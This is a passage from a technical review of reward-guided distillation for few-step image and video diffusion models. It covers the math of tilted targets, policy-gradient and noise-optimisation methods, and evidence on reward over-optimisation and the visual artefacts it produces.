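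The logarithm turns the product in $\tilde p$ into a sum, $\log\tilde p(x) = \log p(x) + \beta r(x) - \log Z$. Substituting this gives:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{matching}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)]}_{\text{reward}} \;+\; \log Z$$

$Z$ depends on the teacher and the reward but not on the student, so it does not affect training. The rest of the objective is the original matching objective minus $\beta$ times the student's mean reward. Adding a reward term to distribution matching is therefore the same as matching a tilted teacher, and Huang and colleagues build their method on this result. A KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so a student with unlimited capacity and perfect training would match $\tilde p$ exactly.

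The gradients show where the two terms balance. Matching moves an output along the teacher's score minus the student's, and the reward adds $\beta\nabla r$. The total is zero when:

$$s_{\text{student}}(x) = s_{\text{teacher}}(x) + \beta\,\nabla r(x)$$

This is the score function of $\tilde p$. In practice, the student that minimises the combined loss is not exactly the tilted teacher, because DMD compares noisy versions of the two distributions and averages over many noise levels, whereas the reward applies only to the clean output. Guidance shifts the target further.

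Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMD}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$, where the second term can be ReFL or one of several reinforcement-learning losses. Their reference model is the original teacher, whereas PSO measures drift from the distilled student, which may already have dropped some of the teacher's modes.

Both groups delay the full reward because an untrained student's four-step outputs are too incoherent to score reliably. Huang and colleagues train with distribution matching alone for 1,500 updates, then add the reward for another 1,000. Jiang and colleagues also use the reward in the first stage, but only to weight each output's matching gradient, which they multiply by $\exp(r(x)/r_{\max})$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the current batch. If the rewards are positive, no weight exceeds $e$, or about 2.7. This weighting needs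 no gradient from the reward model, so scoring a complete four-step image takes little compute.

Although Jiang and colleagues also call this weighting reward-tilted, it does not have the same optimum. A student that already matched the teacher would have a score difference of zero everywhere, so no weighting could move it beyond the teacher's distribution. The weights only help a limited student fit the higher-reward parts of that distribution. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the gains from weighting alone level off, which is why their second stage maximises the reward directly.

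### An optimum that is already over-optimised

A small example shows what the tilted target does when the reward model is wrong about a rare kind of image. Suppose the teacher produces only three kinds:

| Kind of image | Teacher's probability | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| Attractive | 0.090 | 1 | 1 |
| Artefact | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

The reward model's scores are right for the first two and badly wrong for the third. At $\beta = 1$, tilting multiplies the three probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^3$, giving 0.909, 0.245 and 0.020. Dividing these by their sum, $Z = 1.174$, gives the second row below.

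| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Attractive | Artefact | Mean reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.208 | 0.017 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.336 | 0.204 | 0.95 | −0.07 |

A moderate reward weight $\beta$ improves the student. At $\beta = 1$ the student generates attractive images more than twice as often as the teacher, and artefacts are still rare. True quality peaks at about $\beta = 1.2$. By $\beta = 2$ a fifth of the images are artefacts and the student is worse than its teacher, even though its mean reward is ten times the teacher's.

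The teacher draws the artefact 90 times less often than the attractive image, but each unit of $\beta$ divides that ratio by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The teacher's low probability for the artefact therefore delays the damage until $\beta$ is larger, but doesn't prevent it. Only a teacher probability of exactly zero would rule out the artefact at every $\beta$.

The artefacts in this example result from the objective, not from a failure in training. The objective is the matching term minus the weighted reward, and lower is better. At $\beta = 2$, copying the teacher gives −0.19, while the tilted distribution gives −0.68. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore produce the student with 20 percent artefacts, so fixing this requires a smaller $\beta$, a different reward or a different anchor.

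Failing to reach the tilted distribution is a separate problem. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) studies reward guidance, which steers a many-step generator while it runs, without changing its weights. Exact guidance requires averaging over all the images that could follow from the current noisy one, but practical methods estimate this average from one or a few samples.

In the simplest case, the images follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$ and the reward falls with squared distance from an ideal point. With reward weight $\lambda$, exact tilting shrinks the variance to $v/(1+2\lambda v)$, while the one-sample estimate shrinks it to $v\,e^{-2\lambda v}$. If $\lambda v = 1$, exact tilting keeps a third of the variance and the one-sample estimate keeps only 14 percent. Dandapanthula and Boffi trace reward hacking to this kind of approximation. Their result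 shows that hacking can arise even with a simple reward model, but exact tilting would not have prevented the student's failure in the example above.

### Rewards without a usable gradient

Some useful rewards are not differentiable. GenEval, for instance, checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. A small change to the pixels usually leaves the score the same, so the score provides no useful gradient for training.

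Policy-gradient methods need only the reward's value, not its gradient. They treat sampling as a series of random choices and make the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely. The training signal is noisy because a single score reflects all the choices made during sampling. Clark and colleagues used the gradient of an aesthetic reward to reach high scores more than 200 times faster than with a policy-gradient method.

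Few-step models add a complication. A four-step student typically adds fresh noise after the first three steps and none after the fourth, so only three steps involve random choices. Huang and colleagues treat the two kinds of step separately. For a student with $K$ steps that pass through $x_{t_0}, x_{t_1}, \ldots, x_{t_K} = x_0$, the reward gradient is:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t_k}|x_{t_{k-1}})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla r(x_0)^{\top}\,\partial_\theta G_\theta(x_{t_{K-1}})\right]$$

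In the first term, $\pi_\theta$ is the Gaussian probability of moving from one noisy latent to the next. The second term is computed by ordinary backpropagation through the last step, which works directly only if the reward is differentiable.

To reduce the noise in the first term, Huang and colleagues use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method that came from language models. For each prompt the student makes a group of 24 images, and the program replaces each raw reward with its standing in the group:

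$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the reward is a simple pass or fail and 6 of the 24 images pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing image gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing image gets about −0.58. Training makes the steps that produced the passing images more likely and those that produced the failing images less likely. If all 24 pass or all fail, the rewards don't differ, so the prompt contributes nothing to training.

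Huang and colleagues also let the noise vary between the 24 runs at only two of the three random steps, which they choose anew for each prompt. All the runs share the same noise at the remaining step. Differences in reward then come from fewer sources, which makes it easier to assign credit.

With only one step, this approach has no random choices to work with, because the starting noise fully determines the image. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) report several limitations of policy-based methods for generators with one or two steps. They instead train a second network, in SDXL's latent space, to imitate the non-differentiable reward, and then use that network's gradient. *TDM-R1* (2026) also trains a differentiable surrogate, but its surrogate gives a separate reward for each step. Its student samples deterministically, so each intermediate point leads to one final image, and that image's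 score applies unambiguously to the point.

*Flash-DMD* (2025) compares candidates before they are fully denoised. At a high-noise step, the student generates several noisy latents from the same starting point. A latent reward model scores these compressed representations directly, and the scores determine the winners and losers. The student trains on the resulting preference loss alongside the distillation loss. High-noise steps are useful for this comparison because the candidates still differ in layout.

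*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that using a learned surrogate for the reward requires collecting data and building a suitable model, even when the original reward is accurate and readily available. The student then trains on an approximation of the reward, so any error in the approximation becomes part of the training signal.

### Optimising the noise and leaving the weights alone

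A one-step generator $M$ turns a noise sample $z$ into an image $M(z)$. Since different noise gives different images, a user can look for a noise sample whose image scores well and never retrain the model. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, write the usual objective as:

$$\max_{z}\; r(M(z)) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(z)$$

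The program generates an image, scores it, sends the gradient back through the frozen generator to the noise, adjusts the noise slightly and repeats. An older method, DOODL, sent the gradient back through every step of a many-step model. With a one-step student, each round calls the generator only once.

Noise optimisation moves the extra computation from training to image generation. Hwang and Sung estimate that reward fine-tuning takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours for each reward, after which generating an image takes no more compute than before. Noise optimisation needs no training and works with a new reward immediately, but a single image can take minutes, which loses much of the speed gained through distillation.

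The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ keeps the noise close to Gaussian. The generator was trained on Gaussian noise and may produce unrealistic artefacts if unrestricted optimisation changes the noise too much. Early penalties depended only on the magnitude of the noise vector. This is too weak, because sorting a sample's values from lowest to highest turns the noise into a smooth ramp without changing its magnitude. A later method, MPGR, therefore checks whether the noise's frequency spectrum is roughly flat, as it should be for Gaussian noise.

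Hwang and Sung drop the penalty and instead project the gradient, before each update, onto a set of vectors that resemble Gaussian noise. In these vectors, every block of 16 frequency coefficients has the size that theory predicts. This removes the need to choose $\lambda$ and adds 0.04 percent to the running time. For one reward, the method reached a score comparable to MPGR's in 30 percent of the time.

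Realistic noise restricts the search to images that the student might have produced by chance, and these include rare failures. Drawing 1,000 random images from a student with the three-outcome distribution above and keeping the one with the highest reward would select an artefact 63 percent of the time.

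## What happens to the output when the reward is pushed too hard?

Researchers have measured reward over-optimisation in language models closely enough to fit a curve to it. For few-step image generators, the evidence is limited to scores at a few settings, sample images and a small number of human comparisons. This evidence suggests that different rewards damage images in different ways, and that reward scores often don't reflect the damage.

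### The curve in language models

To find where quality peaks, researchers need an independent measure of quality at many points during training. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers from a language model. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

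The experiments optimised the reward with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, so that a larger $d$ means the model has moved further. The gold scores closely followed two formulas:

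$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. (This $\beta$ is not the reward weight used in distillation.) The peak for reinforcement learning is where the derivative, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, equals zero:

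$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, then falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at $e$, or about 2.7, times the distance of its own peak.

Because $\alpha/\beta$ is in an exponent, a slightly better reward model can allow much more optimisation. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to one of 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. In the experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. The size of the language model mattered much less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

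Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The gold model is also itself a reward model with the same architecture as the smaller ones, so they may share errors that people would notice.

Later work found the same pattern with other measures of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, measuring quality by GPT-4's choices. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an experiment that trained a separate reward model on each half of a preference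 dataset. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If that formula continues to hold, another gain of the same size as the one from this 500-fold increase would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A formula in $\log M$ fits the results for their smallest reward model almost as well, and under it the same gain would take 150 million.

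### Is there a similar curve for few-step generators?

Nobody appears to have fitted such a curve for a few-step image or video model. One difficulty is measuring $d$, because a one-step generator, unlike a language model, gives no usable probability for its outputs. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this problem, since its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for any generator that rarely repeats an output. Researchers could therefore trace the best-of-$n$ curve for a one-step student, given enough human judgements.

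The clearest plots for images come from slower models. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained flow models with reinforcement learning and tracked both the training reward and a gold score. The reward kept rising, but the gold score soon began to fall and kept falling. The images lost variety and detail, and matched their prompts less well.

*NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports three checkpoints from one such run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on PickScore. RealScore comes from a detector of AI-generated images and is higher when an image looks more like a photograph. The last column is a rating by multimodal language models.

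| Training iteration | PickScore | RealScore | Quality rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.898 | 0.259 | 6.08 |
| 180 | 0.901 | 0.252 | 5.99 |
| 200 | 0.905 | 0.240 | 6.05 |

Realism fell steadily as the reward rose, but the quality rating barely changed. Three points near the end of training aren't enough to show where quality peaked, and the peak would depend on how quality was measured.

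In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) come closest to describing the curve for few-step students. They train a student by reinforcement learning alone, without a distillation loss. The main reward is the similarity between the student's finished image and the teacher's, measured by pretrained image encoders. One student makes Stable Diffusion images in five steps instead of 50. The reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off, so the researchers used FID on held-out data to decide when to stop training. Because this reward mostly measures imitation of the teacher, the result suggests that over-optimisation can occur even without a model of human taste.

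*Flash-DMD* trains a four-step student of SDXL by alternating updates that raise a latent reward with updates that match the teacher's distribution, and it tests several ratios of the two. Increasing the ratio of reward updates to matching updates from 1:1 to 10:1 raised PickScore from 0.2330 to 0.2344 but lowered the HPSv2 score from 0.2945 to 0.2874. A third preference model, MPS, gave its highest score at 2:1 and its lowest at 10:1. This looks like the start of the expected curve, but the differences are small. Each run also had about the same total number of iterations, so runs with more reward updates had fewer matching updates.

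### Training the same student on four rewards

The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, in which Li and colleagues changed the reward and kept almost everything else the same. One student trained with only the consistency loss, and each of the others added a reward from CLIPScore, PickScore, ImageReward or HPSv2.1. The teacher was Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the training data was CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images. Each student trained for 10,000 iterations on eight A100 GPUs.

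The reward-trained students used smaller batches, so they processed 400,000 images in total, while the plain student processed 2.56 million. Batch size had little effect, so this difference in image count probably doesn't explain the gaps between the plain student and the others.

Each HPSv2.1 score in the table is the mean over four styles of prompt (anime, photos, concept art and paintings). FID was measured on captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs.

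| Model | Steps | Mean HPSv2.1 | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50 | 25.1 | 12.66 |
| Student, no reward | 4 | 20.2 | 19.05 |
| Student, CLIPScore | 4 | 27.5 | 19.22 |
| Student, PickScore | 4 | 29.1 | 22.02 |
| Student, HPSv2.1 | 4 | 34.0 | 25.11 |
| Student, ImageReward | 4 | 31.7 | 42.69 |

Every reward raised the student's HPSv2.1 score above the teacher's. The effect on FID varied much more. CLIPScore left it almost unchanged, while ImageReward more than doubled it. The student trained with ImageReward produces pictures covered in fine noise, yet it has the second-highest HPSv2.1 score in the table.

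The ImageReward student's FID worsened from 32.12 with two steps to 42.69 with four, while the mean HPSv2.1 score rose slightly, from 31.0 to 31.7. This is probably because the student had learned to add noise, so each further step added more. The CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 students also had a worse FID with four steps than with two, by about one point each.

People can prefer images with a worse FID, so the smaller increases, from 19 to 22 or 25, don't prove that the images got worse. For ImageReward the increase is far larger, and the images are visibly noisy.

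### The artefacts of each reward

Li and colleagues then raised the reward weight $\beta$ to extreme values for the other three rewards. ImageReward hadn't needed this, since the noise already appeared at its normal weight of 1. Each of the others produced a different fault:

- With HPSv2.1, objects named in the prompt appeared several times and the colours became too saturated.
- With PickScore, the colours became muted.
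- With CLIPScore, the words of the prompt appeared as visible text in the picture, and the image became less attractive. Some of the samples compare the normal weight of 5 with a weight of 100.

Li and colleagues conclude that pushing a preference-trained reward too hard favours visual appeal over agreement with the prompt, while pushing CLIPScore too hard does the opposite. The written words and saturated colours fit this conclusion. The repeated objects fit it less well, because drawing four dogs when the prompt asks for one exaggerates the prompt instead of neglecting it.

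The evidence for these faults is sample images, without scores at each weight, so it shows what failure looks like but not how large $\beta$ must be before quality starts to fall. Li and colleagues also used samples to judge checkpoints saved after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 iterations. Students trained on rewards that favour visual appeal made good images by 2,000 iterations, while images from the student trained on CLIPScore were still blurry.

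### Does resizing hide the noise?

HPSv2.1 gave high scores to the noisy images from the ImageReward student. Li and colleagues suggest this is because reward models shrink an image before scoring it. The teacher's images are 768 pixels wide and the reward model's input is 224 pixels wide, so each input pixel covers about 12 original pixels. If resizing averages those pixels and their noise is independent, the noise drops to about 29 percent of its original strength. Li and colleagues also show shrunken samples in which the noise is much harder to see.

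This is a good explanation of why HPSv2.1 misses the noise, but it doesn't explain where the noise comes from. HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore also shrink images to 224 pixels, and none of them produced this noise even at extreme weights, so something specific to ImageReward must be involved.

The gradient shows the same gap. Write resizing as a matrix $A$, so that the reward for an image $x$ is $r(Ax)$. Now suppose that resizing completely removes some pattern $v$, so that $Av = 0$. The reward's gradient along that pattern is:

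$$v^{\top}\nabla_x\, r(Ax) = v^{\top}A^{\top}\nabla r(Ax) = (Av)^{\top}\nabla r(Ax) = 0$$

A pattern that disappears completely when the image is resized can't change the reward, so the gradient never directly pushes the student to add it. Either part of the noise survives resizing and raises the ImageReward score, or the noise is a side effect of some other change that raises the score. Resizing would then explain only why the reward doesn't penalise the noise.

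### What people preferred

Li and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images from the CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 students with those from the teacher and the plain student. They used 1,632 prompts from the PartiPrompts set and 3,200 from the HPSv2 test set. For each pair, the workers chose which image they preferred overall, which was more attractive, and which better matched the prompt.

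The two-step CLIPScore student generally beat the 50-step teacher on both sets of prompts, although CLIPScore did not learn from human preferences. On the HPSv2 prompts, the overall preferences for the four-step students were:

| Student | Preferred to the 50-step teacher | Preferred to the plain four-step student | Mean HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 59.4% | 81.7% | 27.5 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57.1% | 69.0% | 34.0 |

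(The paper's text attributes both rows of percentages to the CLIPScore student. The second row must belong to the HPSv2.1 student, because the text goes on to discuss why people preferred the CLIPScore student's images even though HPSv2.1 scored them lower.)

The second student scores 6.5 points higher on HPSv2.1, a larger gap than the one between the CLIPScore student and the teacher. The workers' choices favour the CLIPScore student instead. With one vote per prompt, chance could almost account for the 2.3-point difference against the teacher, but not for the 12.7-point difference against the plain student. Nobody compared the two students directly, so the size of the CLIPScore student's lead is uncertain.

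Workers' answers to the other two questions suggest a reason. They rated the HPSv2.1 student much higher for attractiveness than for overall preference or agreement with the prompt. The CLIPScore student's ratings were more even, with attractiveness slightly lower than the rest. Li and colleagues infer that over-optimising for HPSv2.1 can produce attractive images that follow the prompt less closely.

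People still preferred the images from the student trained on HPSv2.1 to the teacher's, even though the student's FID was twice as high. Li and colleagues also used VIEScore, in which GPT-4o rates each image for quality and agreement with the prompt. Its ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.45 between two people. The table shows the VIEScore results for two other teachers, with the HPSv2.1 weight still at 1.

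| Teacher | Model | Steps | Agreement with prompt | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Teacher | 25 | 6.77 | 6.63 | 6.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Student, no reward | 4 | 6.75 | 5.88 | 6.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Student, HPSv2.1 | 4 | 7.55 | 7.02 | 7.11 |
| SDXL | Teacher | 25 | 8.23 | 7.73 | 7.83 |
| SDXL | Student, no reward | 4 | 7.26 | 6.43 | 6.65 |
| SDXL | Student, HPSv2.1 | 4 | 8.10 | 7.46 | 7.64 |

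At this weight, the reward improved both quality and agreement with the prompt over the plain student. The human results therefore suggest that HPSv2.1 overstated a real improvement. There is no human comparison for the ImageReward or PickScore students, so the only evidence against ImageReward is FID and the visible noise.

### Oil-painted and smoothed images

Other reward-trained students have different faults. *Flash-DMD* describes images from Hyper-SD, which was trained with ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, as overexposed and like oil paintings. It describes images from a student tuned with PSO on PickScore as smooth and lacking detail. These judgements come from the developers of a competing method and rest on sample images. They are still plausible, since Hyper-SD's own developers warned that their feedback training could shift the style.

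*Flash-DMD* also scored the models on 10,000 COCO prompts. The PSO student here started from DMD2, so comparing the PSO and DMD2 rows shows the effect of PSO.

| Model | Steps | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (teacher) | 50 | 0.714 | 0.2265 | 0.2865 | 11.87 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.2309 | 0.2937 | 12.41 |
| DMD2 with PSO | 4 | 0.916 | 0.2338 | 0.2897 | 12.53 |
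| Hyper-SD | 4 | 1.085 | 0.2324 | 0.3030 | 12.45 |
| Flash-DMD | 4 | 1.004 | 0.2346 | 0.2930 | 12.84 |

Hyper-SD has the highest ImageReward score, as expected for a model trained on ImageReward. It also has the highest HPSv2 score, so it would look like the best model on those two scores alone. PSO raised three of the four scores and lowered HPSv2, which could be an early sign of over-optimisation or just a difference in how the reward models score images.

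Comparing these students with those of Li and colleagues shows that the reward alone doesn't determine the artefact. ImageReward produced fine noise in one student and an oil-painted look in another, while PickScore produced muted colours in one and smooth surfaces in another. The methods differed in their teachers, losses and reward weights, and Hyper-SD used additional rewards, so the results can't show which of these differences mattered.

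Pan and colleagues measured how much brightness varies within each image before and after reward training. The variance rose by 24 percent in one set-up and 46 percent in another, which appears as harsh contrast, over-sharpened edges, very dark shadows and washed-out highlights. Their models were not distilled, so these faults are not unique to few-step students.

### The problem with testing on the training reward

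Testing a student on the reward it trained on is circular, because the score rises both when the images improve and when they exploit the reward model. In Li and colleagues' human comparison, for example, the student with the highest score was not the one people liked most.

Testing on a different reward model helps only partly. HPSv2.1 had no role in training the ImageReward student and still failed to detect the noise. Reward models can fail to detect the same flaws because they have similar designs and training data and the same resizing step.

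In a small experiment, *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) trains a predictor on HPSv2 scores and uses it to choose promising starting noise for SDXL. Three versions of the predictor improved the HPSv2 score on 52 to 58 of 100 prompts. Only 37 to 43 prompts improved on both HPSv2 and HPSv3, so more than a quarter of the gains did not carry over even to a newer reward model in the same series. Choosing the starting noise also optimises the reward much less aggressively than training a student's weights on it.

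Reward models also become less accurate as image generators improve. *HPSv3* reports how often several of them picked the image that people preferred, on their original test data and on a newer set called HPDv3:

| Reward model | Accuracy on its original test set | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | – | 76.9% |

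The plain CLIP model scored only 48.6 percent on HPDv3, slightly below chance. HPSv3 has an advantage on that set because both come from the same project. But it also beat PickScore on PickScore's own test data, 72.8 percent to 70.5, so familiar data doesn't fully explain its lead. For a student model trained on one of the older rewards, HPSv3 is a better check than another older reward.

General-purpose multimodal models are another option, and they don't need training on preference scores. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) compared the judgements of several such models with those of humans. The easiest task was checking whether the requested objects were present. Judging artefacts, style and aesthetics was consistently harder, and over-optimised images tend to fail in these areas. On overall preference, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward did better than three of the multimodal models,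 including GPT-4o-mini. The multimodal models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Two images can also have almost the same reward and very different quality. Pan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore twice, once with a penalty that discourages the excess contrast. The model scored 0.869 without the penalty and 0.866 with it. Yet two multimodal judges preferred the version with the penalty in 64 and 67 percent of comparisons, and the version without it in 35 and 30 percent. In another set-up, both judges preferred the version with the penalty, but the detector rated it as slightly less realistic. Independent measures can therefore conflict with each other as well as with the reward.

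Fixing a fault in generated images can lower their aesthetic score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward that penalises visible artefacts, such as distorted structures. The images became more realistic and less saturated, but their aesthetic scores sometimes fell slightly. The paper attributes this to the reduced saturation, which suggests that aesthetic models partly reward the excess saturation that the new reward removes. A small drop in an aesthetic score is therefore weak evidence that a fix has failed.

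Video evaluation has a similar overlap between reward and metric. VBench uses ViCLIP to score overall consistency, one of its dimensions, and T2V-Turbo uses ViCLIP as one of its video reward models. A student trained with ViCLIP as a reward can therefore raise its VBench total by exploiting ViCLIP's errors. The other dimensions dilute this effect, but several of them also rely on learned models. To test whether the student has really improved, human raters need to compare its videos with those of a student trained without the reward.

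## Why can a generator exploit its reward model, and are few-step models more exposed?

A generator can exploit its reward model because training raises the whole score, including the part that comes from the reward model's error. The score of an output $x$ is $r(x) = q(x) + e(x)$, where $q$ is the output's true quality and $e$ is the error. Training follows the gradient of the sum, $\nabla q + \nabla e$, and cannot separate the two terms.

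The size of the errors determines how much of a higher score is real. Suppose quality and error vary independently across outputs and follow normal distributions with variances $v_q$ and $v_e$. For each extra point of score, the average gain in true quality is then:

$$\frac{v_q}{v_q + v_e}$$

Half of the gain in score is real if quality and error have equal variances, but only a tenth is real if the error variance is nine times the quality variance. The real gain is never negative under these assumptions, so they can't explain why quality falls. Quality falls only if the errors favour bad outputs, or if training damages outputs in ways the score doesn't reflect. Researchers disagree about where such errors lie and why training leads the generator to them, although several of their explanations could hold for the same model.

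### Outputs unlike the reward model's training data

A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, and its scores for anything very different are little more than guesses. Training changes what the generator produces, so it can move the outputs outside that set. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, call this distributional escape. They tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open text-to-video model, against a latent reward model that they had trained on preference pairs and then frozen. An anchor, the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos, stayed on throughout this run:

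| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Score of real videos | Score of generated videos | Feature spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.74 |

Feature spread measures how far apart generated videos lie in the reward model's internal features, relative to real videos. A value below 1 means the generated videos cluster more tightly. As the reward rose, the generated videos lost more than half their motion and became more alike. In a larger sample from a frozen-reward run, real and generated videos formed almost completely separate groups. Only 1.3 percent of nearest neighbours came from the other group, and the generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones.

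Without the anchor, the failure was much faster. The reward reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed a grid pattern by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

These results fit the explanation, but the frozen-reward runs are inconsistent. At step 500 of the run above, image quality had barely changed and motion had fallen. At the same step in the paper's frozen-reward ablation, image quality had fallen to 60.01 and motion was about as high as before training. In another anchored run, the reward showed no clear rise over 2,500 updates. The reward model also scored generated videos above real ones before any optimisation, so training widened an existing gap.

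The measurement is also limited because it uses the reward model's own features. A tiny change that inflates the reward would shift those features too, even if the video still looked much like the training data. Here the loss of motion is large and visible, so the videos themselves had moved away from the real ones.

Su and colleagues suggest three reasons why latent rewards fail so quickly. Latents are continuous, so small changes can move the score. There is no decoder between the generator and the reward model. The reward gradient reaches the generator through a single denoising step. In their design, the reward model also uses features from the generator's network, so an update to the generator can alter those features and raise the score without improving the video.

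Work on images gives some support to the same idea. According to a survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), GARDO penalises samples where the reward model is uncertain, on the assumption that hacking often occurs there. *GARDO* (2025) reports better scores on rewards outside training than Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to flow models. But GARDO also updates its reference model and rewards variety, so the result doesn't show that the uncertainty penalty caused the improvement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that training on many different reward models led to images with artefacts. One plausible reason is that annotators rarely saw such images, so none of the reward models learned to give them low scores.

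Generators can also exploit rewards that measure something other than taste. *GDRO* (2026) describes a Flow-GRPO run that rewarded legible text in images. Between steps 160 and 400, the text score rose from 0.871 to 0.954, while a corrected score fell from 0.548 to 0.481. The paper uses the peak of the corrected score to mark the start of hacking.

A generator can trade general quality for one skill even when it learns from preference pairs instead of a separate reward model's scores, so moving outside a reward model's training data can't be the whole explanation either. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) names drift as a root cause of reward hacking and studies methods that learn from a dataset of preference pairs. One of these, FlowDPO, learned from pairs chosen for text rendering. It scored 0.835 on that skill, compared with 0.724 for the paper's own method, but did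 worse on all three other measures.

### Steep reward gradients

Image classifiers have a well-known weakness: a change too small for people to notice can completely alter the predicted label. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward models have the same weakness and that training finds it. They measure it by how far the score can fall within a small distance $\rho$ of an image:

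$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\right] \approx \rho\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla r(x)\|$$

The approximation holds for small $\rho$. When the sharpness $S$ is large, tiny changes to the pixels have a large effect on the score.

One study tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness alongside scores from PickScore and ImageReward, two reward models not used in training. Sharpness correlated negatively with both, at −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

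Their remedy tests the idea more directly by maximising the lowest score among nearby images rather than the score of the image itself, which removes the benefit of a narrow peak. It also maximises the lowest score under small changes to the generator's weights. The table shows results on the HPSv2 prompts for ReFL and AlignProp (Prabhudesai et al.).

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
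|---|---|---|---|
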